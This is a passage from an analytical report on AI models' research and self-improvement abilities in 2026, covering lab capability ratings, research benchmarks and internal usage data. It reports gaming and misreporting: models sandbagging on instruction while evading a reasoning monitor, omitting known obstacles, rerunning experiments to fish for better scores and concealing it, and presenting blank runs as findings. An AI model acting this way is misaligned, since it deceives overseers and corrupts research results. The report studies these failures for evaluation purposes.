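| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model on one chip | Training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small existing model on a chosen benchmark within five hours | Share of the gap to a professionally trained version closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among a reference set of strong solutions |

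NanoGPT has the simplest formula. If the supplied training script takes time *t*_baseline to reach the target and the model's version takes *t*_trial, then

score = (*t*_baseline − *t*_trial) / *t*_baseline

with negative results counted as 0. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 would mean training a language model in no time at all. The best human solution scores 0.7238, so it needs only 27.6% of the original time and is about 3.6 times as fast.

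The formula gives less credit for the same proportional speedup as scores rise. If the original script takes 100 minutes, cutting that to 50 raises the score from 0 to 0.50. The human record corresponds to 27.6 minutes on this scale. Doubling the speed of that solution would be remarkable, but it would raise the score only from 0.72 to 0.86.

PostTrainBench Lite compares the model's result with two fixed points:

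score = (*S*_trial − *S*_base) / (*S*_instruct − *S*_base)

Here *S*_base is the benchmark score of the original small model, *S*_instruct is the score of the version its developer trained to follow instructions, and *S*_trial is the score of the version the tested agent produced. If those are 20, 70 and 55, the agent scores 0.7. OpenAI caps the result at 1, so an agent whose version beat the developer's would score the same as one whose version matched it. Another language model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and reduces the score to 0 if it finds any.

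These are good tests of research engineering. The agent must choose data, try out settings, read its own results and decide what to change, and in PostTrainBench Lite it must do so within a fixed time. The tasks are also all bounded, because OpenAI supplies the goal and the measure. OpenAI notes that success at NanoGPT doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and run training at the scale of a leading model. A high score would be reasonable evidence that a model matches the engineering assistant described in the definition of High, but little evidence of whether it could choose a research question.

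OpenAI also replaced its cyber tests as models became too capable for them. For Astra, it dropped the two benchmarks behind its earlier High ratings and adopted several harder ones. The ratings of December 2025 and November 2026 therefore used different tests in both fields, so the series is more useful for seeing which definitions OpenAI thought a model had met than for measuring how fast either ability grew.

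Anthropic found a similar split between cyber and research ability in Mythos Preview, using a different method. Its automated tests of research engineering had largely stopped being useful by the time of Opus 4.6, so it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. None thought so. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic again concluded that its model could not yet accelerate AI research dramatically, mainly because staff who used it every day didn't find it close to replacing research scientists and engineers. The number of Firefox exploits rose from two with Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview, while the verdict on research stayed the same. A yes-or-no verdict can miss a lot of progress, though, and the same staff might well have reported that Mythos Preview was a much better assistant.

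### GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rated both Critical in cybersecurity. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra was also the first of OpenAI's public releases to reach High in AI Self-Improvement, while Sol did not reach it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that count towards the High rating from those included as additional information.

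This pair is the most useful comparison in the record because both models came from one company on the same day, so they differ in fewer ways than, say, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra. Sol is Critical in cyber but still below High in self-improvement, which shows that a model can reach the first threshold without reaching the second. GPT-6 Astra had already provided some evidence of this in September, but that case could also have been explained by OpenAI being slow to recognise a change.

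GPT-6.2 Astra may well be better than Sol at both security and research, even though both models are rated Critical in security. Critical is the top rating, so a model that barely qualifies gets the same label as one far above the threshold.

Outside tests have a similar ceiling. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which security specialists had reviewed and which had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with their cyber safeguards switched off. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

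On that network, nearly all the visible progress came between July and September. The score had little room to rise from September to November, while the self-improvement rating went from below High to High. Someone watching only this test would have seen a dramatic warning in September but almost no change when a model crossed the research threshold.

The High rating also does not cover whether a model reports its work accurately, which research requires. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's findings, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. An engineer who supervises the model closely may catch these omissions and still save a great deal of time. In an autonomous project, the omissions could make the conclusion wrong without anyone noticing, even if the model had improved at every step before the report.

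### How much the lag can reveal

OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and first rated one High in self-improvement in November, about nine months later. The self-improvement rating came about eleven weeks after the Critical cyber rating in September. Both intervals depend on how OpenAI defined its thresholds.

A single general ability could produce the whole sequence of ratings. For example, ability could be scored from 0 to 100, with thresholds at 20 for High in cyber, 60 for Critical in cyber and 80 for High in self-improvement. If GPT-5.2-Codex scored 10, GPT-5.3-Codex 25, GPT-5.6 Sol 50, GPT-6.2 Sol 65, GPT-6 Astra 70 and GPT-6.2 Astra 90, they would receive every rating in the table, even though nothing had transferred from security to research and the two skills differed only in their thresholds. If OpenAI had set the threshold for High in self-improvement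 at 40, GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed it in July, before any model was Critical in cyber.

Transfer or separate growth would fit the ratings just as well. GPT-6 Astra's uneven results are some evidence against a single ability that improves all work equally, but they are compatible with one that improves some kinds of work much more than others.

Public dates are also a poor guide to when a company's models gained each ability. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.2 Astra concerns models it deploys externally, and developers use new models themselves before selling them. The time between the two abilities appearing could be longer or shorter than the time between the announcements.

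A rating below High may result from a weak test or a weak model. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because longer runs or better tools might bring out more ability. A model could also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and when told to hide this, it usually avoided detection by a monitor that read its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this without being told to. It did not report that Astra had deliberately underperformed on the self-improvement tests, but if a model did, the result would look the same as a real lag in ability.

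Even so, the order has some practical value. No model in OpenAI's record reached High in self-improvement before it reached Critical in cyber. For a developer that trains its models broadly, as OpenAI does, a Critical cyber rating seems a sensible point to start testing research ability more often. But the research threshold has been crossed only once, at one company, and eleven weeks is little time to prepare stronger safeguards.

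The rule could also fail for a model that, like Kimi K3, is weaker at security than its general ability would suggest. A low cyber score would not justify postponing the research tests for such a model.

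## Tests of research ability: bounded tasks and whole projects

OpenAI chose and ran the five tests behind its self-improvement ratings, and all of them are bounded tasks. Outside researchers have built similar public tests, and in 2026 a few groups also gave agents whole research projects and graded the results. Models that write code very well do much better on the bounded tasks than on the projects.

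### RE-Bench and the use of extra time

In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems that AI agents and human experts attempted under the same time limits. Every agent METR tested beat the humans when both had two hours, but the humans made better use of extra time and beat the best agent when both had eight.

The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these were no better than the solution METR had supplied, but a few were excellent. On one problem, writing fast low-level code, two models beat the experts. Making many quick attempts can be enough to win when time is short, but learning from failed attempts probably matters more on longer tasks. The models in RE-Bench are long out of date, but agents in 2026 still have trouble using extra time.

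### Current tests with a fixed goal

More recent results come from four public tests: PostTrainBench, the nanoGPT speedrun, *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI adapted the first two for its own set of tests. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts at the speedrun by 18 models.

| Test | The agent's task | Budget | Comparison |
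|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | Train a small base model to do well on a benchmark | A fixed time | The version its developer trained to follow instructions |
| nanoGPT speedrun | Cut the training time of a small language model | Up to eight days on eight chips | The best human solutions |
| MLS-Bench | Invent a better method for one part of a machine-learning system | A limited number of trial runs | At least three strong human methods per task |
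| AI4AI-Bench | Improve the training algorithm in a research project's code | Four hours on one chip, then up to 12 hours to train the result | The project's existing algorithm, with no human attempt |

Agents do best on tasks scored only by time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Prime Intellect experiment in which agents searched through nanoGPT training configurations and beat the human baseline. A smaller contest measures how fast a program can train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 beat the record of 1.98 seconds, and that Claude Fable 5 did best. In the title, "SOTA" means state of the art, and "specification gaming" means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

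A good score on such a contest may come from tuning, which means trying many settings of a method that people invented. MLS-Bench is designed to exclude this. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent may edit only one component, such as the loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce). The agent can't change shared settings, such as the length of training, or simply make the model bigger. It receives the full code of the human methods it has to beat.

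The scoring formula shows how high Lyu and colleagues set the bar. For a measure with no upper limit, a result *x* earns

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *x*_worst)/λ)) − 1, where λ = (*x*_best − *x*_worst) / ln 3

Here *x*_worst and *x*_best are the results of the worst and best human methods, which score 0 and 0.5. If those results are 60 and 70, an agent that reaches 80 scores 0.8. Each task also tests the method in at least three settings and takes the geometric mean of the scores, which heavily penalizes a method that works only in some settings. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.33.

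Lyu and colleagues tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and found that they were far from reliably matching the human methods. The models were better at tuning than at invention, and more computing, search or background material didn't close the gap. Experts who read the submissions rarely found a new mechanism, and when they did, the agent had often justified it weakly.

### What agents change in a training algorithm

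AI4AI-Bench gives agents more freedom. Each of its ten tasks is a complete, frozen code repository from a research project, and each uses a different family of training algorithm. The agent may rewrite anything except the evaluation. It can test its ideas with a substitute measure that takes little compute, but only its code is kept when the four hours end. Chi and colleagues then use that code to train a model from scratch and score the model with a program the agent never had access to.

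On the benchmark's scale, a score of 0 means the model has learned nothing, 0.1 matches the result of the project's own algorithm, and 1 is a perfect result. Six models, most at several levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts. The mean score was 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.191. In 124 attempts, the project ended up worse than it started.

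These numbers look worse than they are. One task removes weights from a language model and measures its *perplexity*, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step. A perfect perplexity of 1 would mean predicting every word of a text with certainty, which no algorithm can do. Chi and colleagues also tested no people, so a skilled researcher with four hours might score 0.2 as well. The benchmark is good evidence that agents often fail to improve existing research code, but it doesn't show how they compare with experts.

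Another language model sorted 263 of the submissions by the part of the training procedure the agent had changed. In 141, the agent had changed only how the run went, for example its length, its learning rate or which saved version to keep. In the other 122, it had changed how the model learns, by altering the loss, the source of supervision, the update rule or the data. These 122 submissions had a mean score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. Some of that difference is due to the agents' underlying models, because stronger models changed how the model learns more often. Higher reasoning effort raised the share of submissions that made such changes from 8% to 64%, and the mean score from 0.094 to 0.196.

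Some of the best results came directly from skill with code. In the weight-removal task, one agent's first attempt gave an implausibly high perplexity of 572. The agent traced the fault to a step that overwrote the input to the network's first layer, so a later step read the wrong data. Finding this fault is the same kind of work as finding a vulnerability. After the repair and some further training, perplexity fell to just over 13, compared with 53.4 for the project's own method.

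In another task, the project trained a model to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning. A few agents instead generated large numbers of puzzles, labelled every step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves, which earned a perfect score. This clever method works only where someone can compute the right answer. The task also has a large effect on the averages. Without it, Opus 5's score drops from 0.250 to 0.205.

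AI4AI-Bench also includes Kimi K3, the model that is much weaker at hacking than its general ability would suggest. At the highest effort setting, K3 averaged 0.174 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity, averaged 0.245. The puzzle task accounts for the whole difference. On the other nine tasks, K3 averaged 0.180 and Sol 0.162. Each model made one attempt per task at that setting, and the two used different software, so their order may be chance. Even so, K3 did better than its cyber score would predict if hacking skill were a good guide to research skill.

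### Rediscovering a method nobody has shown the model

In all these tests the agent starts from a narrow problem, whereas InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye introduced in October 2026, sets a goal and leaves the rest of the project open. The agent had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing method for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from text in bulk. It had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

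Owen and Bye compared the outcome with a real innovation, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the SDPO paper in training or had internet access during the test. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars.

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, and Sol's brought a small one, apparently by reusing older methods it already knew. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. But it also made training much slower, and the figure was only 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method.

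Both models overstated what they had achieved. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. This makes a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score, and the best of twenty about 1.9. The transcripts show that both models understood this. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). In its report, it mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention its own. Both reports also described their methods as more original than they were.

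Owen and Bye call this probable reward hacking, meaning that the models optimized for the score at the expense of the task, though they can't tell how much was deliberate. The motive hardly matters to someone who wants to use the research. Retrying requires a reliable way to check results, and in InnovationEval the agents made their own check unreliable, so a person had to go through every result again.

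Newer models came out before Owen and Bye finished, and these had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Owen and Bye therefore couldn't use them to test whether a model could come up with the idea itself, but they could test whether a model that already knew the idea could make it work.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading |
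| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently memorised | Best score of any model, from a partial copy of SDPO, but below the original |
| Fable 5.1 | Apparently memorised | Tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments |
| Fable 5 | Received the text of the paper | Still below the original |

If the models had lacked only ideas, the last three runs should have matched the paper, so Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck too. Fable 5.1's run suggests that the bottleneck is noticing that a failed experiment may be faulty. SDPO works, so the failures must have come from a fault in the implementation, the settings or the test. A researcher who knew that a method worked elsewhere would look for the fault. A model that can find flaws in an operating system ought to be well equipped to find it too, but nothing crashes here, as with OpenAI's research bugs, so the model has to suspect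 a fault before it starts looking.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues removed the numerical target as well. In what they call a *shadow evaluation*, they gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

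One question was about the "personas", or characters, that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it is meant to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. They could delegate work to other copies of the model and request reviews from AI tools.

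The authors rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify, the conclusions unsupported and the writing almost impossible to understand. These are the two rejections that R&D World reported.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments without help and repaired rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. People had to fix only one technical fault, a known bug in OpenClaw, the software that connected the model to its tools. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators beforehand to predict whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and nine of the eleven who answered expected that they would. In an earlier experiment, a similar set-up with an older model had built and released an iPhone app by itself.

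The agents' first hypotheses were good too. Both reviewers said these hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested them poorly. They used small datasets, often synthetic or hand-picked, and dropped an idea as soon as a test came out negative. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables rejected all six approaches it tried within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible.

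A small experiment can easily lead an agent to reject a correct idea. Suppose a method improves results by half a standard deviation, and an agent compares ten cases with the method and ten without. A standard statistical test at the 5% level will detect the improvement only about 18% of the time. An agent that tested six such ideas would reject about five of them on average, and nearly 30% of the time it would reject all six. With 64 cases in each group, the test would detect the improvement 80% of the time. Both agents could have tested more cases, since they finished with more than half of their usage budget unused.

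The AI reviews contained most of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made, but the papers were still bad. The agents' reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, but it listed fatal flaws next to trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the tool may not be a good judge, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

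Unlike the models in InnovationEval, these agents were honest about their main results, and they gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper copies misreported results in five cases, but the main agent caught all of them. The instructions may explain why these agents were more honest. InnovationEval asked for a higher score, which an agent can get by luck, while these agents had to satisfy a reviewer who complained about weak evidence. This is only a guess, because the models also differed.

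Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables, this time with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol did better at finding a dataset with real changes in it, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money was gone by the time it had a method worth testing on a larger scale. Its other failures were much the same as before.

### Everyday research at Epoch AI

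Much of a researcher's work is more routine than inventing a training method. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees regularly do, such as planning a project, running a pilot experiment or designing a chart. The October round used 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

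Astra's pilot experiment shows how a task can fail at that level. Astra was testing other models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. The code ran as written and produced numbers, so only someone who asked why so many runs were blank would have seen that the results were meaningless. Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into feasible experiments.

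A second round followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have helped much.

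OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra higher than GPT-6 Astra in self-improvement, but both scored 65% on Epoch AI's tasks. If the two rounds of testing are comparable, the engineering gains behind the higher rating did not visibly improve performance on this broader work. However, the tasks include graphic design and writing, so the average could hide an improvement at experiments.

### How much weight the failures can bear

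The whole-project tests cover only three papers, one in InnovationEval and two in the shadow evaluations. Together they include five full attempts by models that didn't know the answer, and all five failed. Even if the attempts were independent, five failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, and they weren't fully independent because they involved only three research questions. The failures are still stronger evidence than their number alone suggests, because the same habits, such as weak tests and a reluctance to start again, appear in the logs of different models working on different questions.

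The human standard may also be too high. Owen and Bye chose a technique that had worked, and Kirgis and colleagues chose papers that their authors had thought good enough to submit to a leading conference. Most research ideas fail, and nobody knows how many human teams would have found something as good as SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours. A fairer comparison would give several experts the same question and budget, as METR did in RE-Bench. Without that comparison, the tests show that agents can't reliably produce successful research, but not how far they are behind an ordinary researcher. A lower standard still wouldn't excuse the inflated reports, or treating blank answers as a discovery.

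The graders in the shadow evaluations were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approaches, and were co-authors of the study. In Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for their position on self-improving AI, and say they would like to collaborate with critics. They recruited colleagues with other views, who disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on an early conclusion. But the papers received marks of 1 and 2 out of 6, so correcting for even a considerable bias would leave both below an acceptable mark, and the agents' own reviews raised many of the same problems.

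Better software around the model might help. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay argued that keeping track of time, deciding when to stop exploring and calling in critics depend as much on that software as on the model. The repeat with OpenAI's software counts against this explanation, but it covered only one question, and Kirgis and colleagues had spent less effort refining that software. After the pilot runs, they also asked Fable 5 to improve their original software, but it made sweeping changes based on a single case, one of the faults it was supposed to correct.

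More time is less likely to help. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing, but the agents with Opus 4.8 didn't use up what they had. The reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, and running more of the same experiments would not have addressed that. Sol did run out of money, so a larger budget might have helped it.

The age of the tested models is a bigger problem. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra has a published result on a whole project of this kind. Fable 5 may not have shown its full ability in InnovationEval, because Anthropic deliberately limited what it can do in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues didn't use it, partly for that reason. Repeating the old tests on newer models won't easily solve this, because each test loses its value as models learn the answers. GPT-6 Astra already knew about SDPO, and one of the two shadow papers has since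 become public. Researchers need a steady supply of unpublished work and experts who can spend days grading it.

The models are improving quickly. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have done. In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over his own tasks, and the models failed all of them. By October, Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The best average score then rose from 65% in October to 82% in November. Failures by models from mid-2026 would be a poor basis for predicting what models will be unable to do in 2027.

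### The stages that coding skill has reached

Set against the stages of a research project, the results don't divide neatly between software and everything else:

| Stage | How far agents get in these tests |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Largely untested, because people nearly always supply the question |
| Forming a hypothesis | Sensible first ideas, close to those of experts, but rarely a new mechanism |
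| Designing the experiment | Often too small, or based on artificial data |
| Implementing | Strong on ordinary research code, unreliable with a delicate new method |
| Debugging | Strong when something crashes or gives an absurd result, weaker when a fault looks like an honest failure |
| Running | Strong on the technical side, poor at pacing time and money |
| Interpreting | Weak, with chance results and faulty set-ups reported as findings |
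| Deciding what to do next | Good at small corrections, poor at abandoning an approach |

The people Owen interviewed in 2024 expected hypothesis formation to be harder for AI to take over than most engineering, so it is surprising that the agents' first ideas impressed the people who knew the subject best. Models are trained on a huge number of papers, and a sensible first idea about a familiar kind of problem may come directly from those papers rather than from coding practice.

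In *TasteVal*, the best model planned experiments more efficiently than human experts. This seems to conflict with the experimental design results from the shadow evaluations, but the tasks differed. Each experiment in *TasteVal* returned a score, and a good plan was one that raised it. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they accepted evidence that no expert would have accepted.

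Coding skill therefore seems to help an agent with a research project only when the agent can tell that something has gone wrong. When it encounters a crash, a missing directory or a perplexity of 572, it looks for the cause and is very good at finding it. But a negative result from ten cases, or a set of runs with a fifth of the answers blank, looks like any other result unless the agent already suspects a flaw in its experiment. Practice at finding vulnerabilities teaches a model to look for flaws in other people's code, but none of these tests shows that it also teaches the model to look for flaws in its own findings.

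## Records from real use and the judgement of researchers

An agent working alone on a whole project often fails because nobody corrects it. Researchers at AI companies use the same models every day and correct the models' mistakes, so the companies' records show how much the models contribute to research that people finish, and which parts people still do themselves.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

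In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified research jobs under a person's direction, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such an intern needs to be good at the middle stages of a project, while people still choose the question and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

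By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. This ratio measures only running time, so an agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed approach adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug.

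OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks and found that every category grew between January and August. Code was the largest category in January. Help with technical problems and monitoring of training runs grew noticeably, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. This fits the view that models have taken over the software-like stages first, but the measure exaggerates the pattern because OpenAI counted tokens. Deciding to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than coding one, so planning would be a small share even if agents did all of it.

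OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, so they were the joint work of a person and a model. The analysis also left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which in research may be the ones that require the most judgement.

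The clearest gain was in troubleshooting. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding its office hours because so few people came. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had much more computing power by then, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents.

One episode from July looked like a bigger step. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short, rather vague prompt. Sol found suitable training settings, chose the chips, launched the training and checked that it was running properly. An OpenAI researcher said a team of senior researchers might once have done this work. Another employee, Jason Liu, later explained that Sol had adapted most of the settings from its own post-training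 to suit a smaller model. He thought the job would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

Saving a month of skilled labour with one prompt is impressive, but Sol didn't have to invent anything to do it. When it had to invent a post-training method, in InnovationEval, it achieved little. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. But a company gives interns tasks it can already define, so his remark also concerns defined work rather than invention.

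OpenAI's record also shows that evidence of a model's cyber skill can temporarily reduce its use in research, whatever that skill implies about its research ability. In August, early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity led the company to restrict the model to more secure computing environments. The next week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

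### Code, experiments and leadership at Anthropic

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts don't measure quality.

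In a note for METR (2026), Kwa tried to work out how much extra research the eightfold increase implies. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law would let output no more than double, and the amount of code with it. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers can use extra code to replace some of the other work, for example by testing an idea they would once have thought through. A common economic formula for this kind of substitution, the Cobb-Douglas function, gives

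gain in research output = *M*^*β*

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that went into coding. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, output rises 2.83 times. If coding took only 30% of the time, the gain would be 1.9 times.

The calculation assumes that each new line of code is as useful as the old ones. A reader replied that having code that is easy to produce lets their team test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. If half of the new code were useless, *M* would be 4 and the gain would fall from 2.83 to 2. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

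Anthropic also tests each new Claude model on a task with a fixed goal, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a real gain in training speed, because the exact figure depends on how inefficient the original code was, but it is still a large improvement on a bounded research task.

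Another Anthropic project gave agents much more freedom. They had to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem that will matter if AI systems become too capable for people to check. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, the humans' result would be equivalent to 64.6% and the agents' to 79.4%.

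The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, but the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves. This is a far better result than the two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The main difference may be that the agents received a score after every experiment and could see whether they were getting closer. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't carry over cleanly to commercial-size models, and a high score on the original problem didn't indicate this.

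In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The figure is one of several measurements that the company plans to publish regularly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power.

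The meaning of such a percentage depends heavily on what is being counted. In a 100-hour project with eight tasks, Claude might lead three coding tasks that take 60 hours, while a person leads the other five, including the choice of question. Claude would then lead 38% of the tasks, 60% of the hours and none of the decisions about what to study. "Leading" a task could also mean choosing the steps towards a goal that somebody else set. A figure of 26% is therefore compatible with very different levels of autonomous research ability. The trend will be more useful than the level if Anthropic keeps its definition the same, especially if it reports separately on choosing questions and interpreting results.

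### Productivity trials and surveys

Companies' figures for usage and output have no comparison group, but a 2025 trial by METR did. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

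The 19% figure is now out of date, and METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in 2026 than it did then. METR tried to measure the change with a new trial, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. This makes the measured benefit too small. For example, if AI doubled the speed of half of all developers and didn't help the rest, and only the rest joined, the trial would find no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

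The finding about self-deception has held up better, and it affects how much one can learn by asking researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the answers were little evidence of the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

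Even an accurate survey answer about speed can mislead, because a researcher who finishes ten minor analyses in the time of one may have produced little more of value. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its own survey of AI users. It regards surveys as cheap and flawed, but useful alongside other evidence.

### The pace of progress at one company

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by measuring how quickly a company's models improve. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data. METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined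 tasks about twice as fast as before.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that METR made using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

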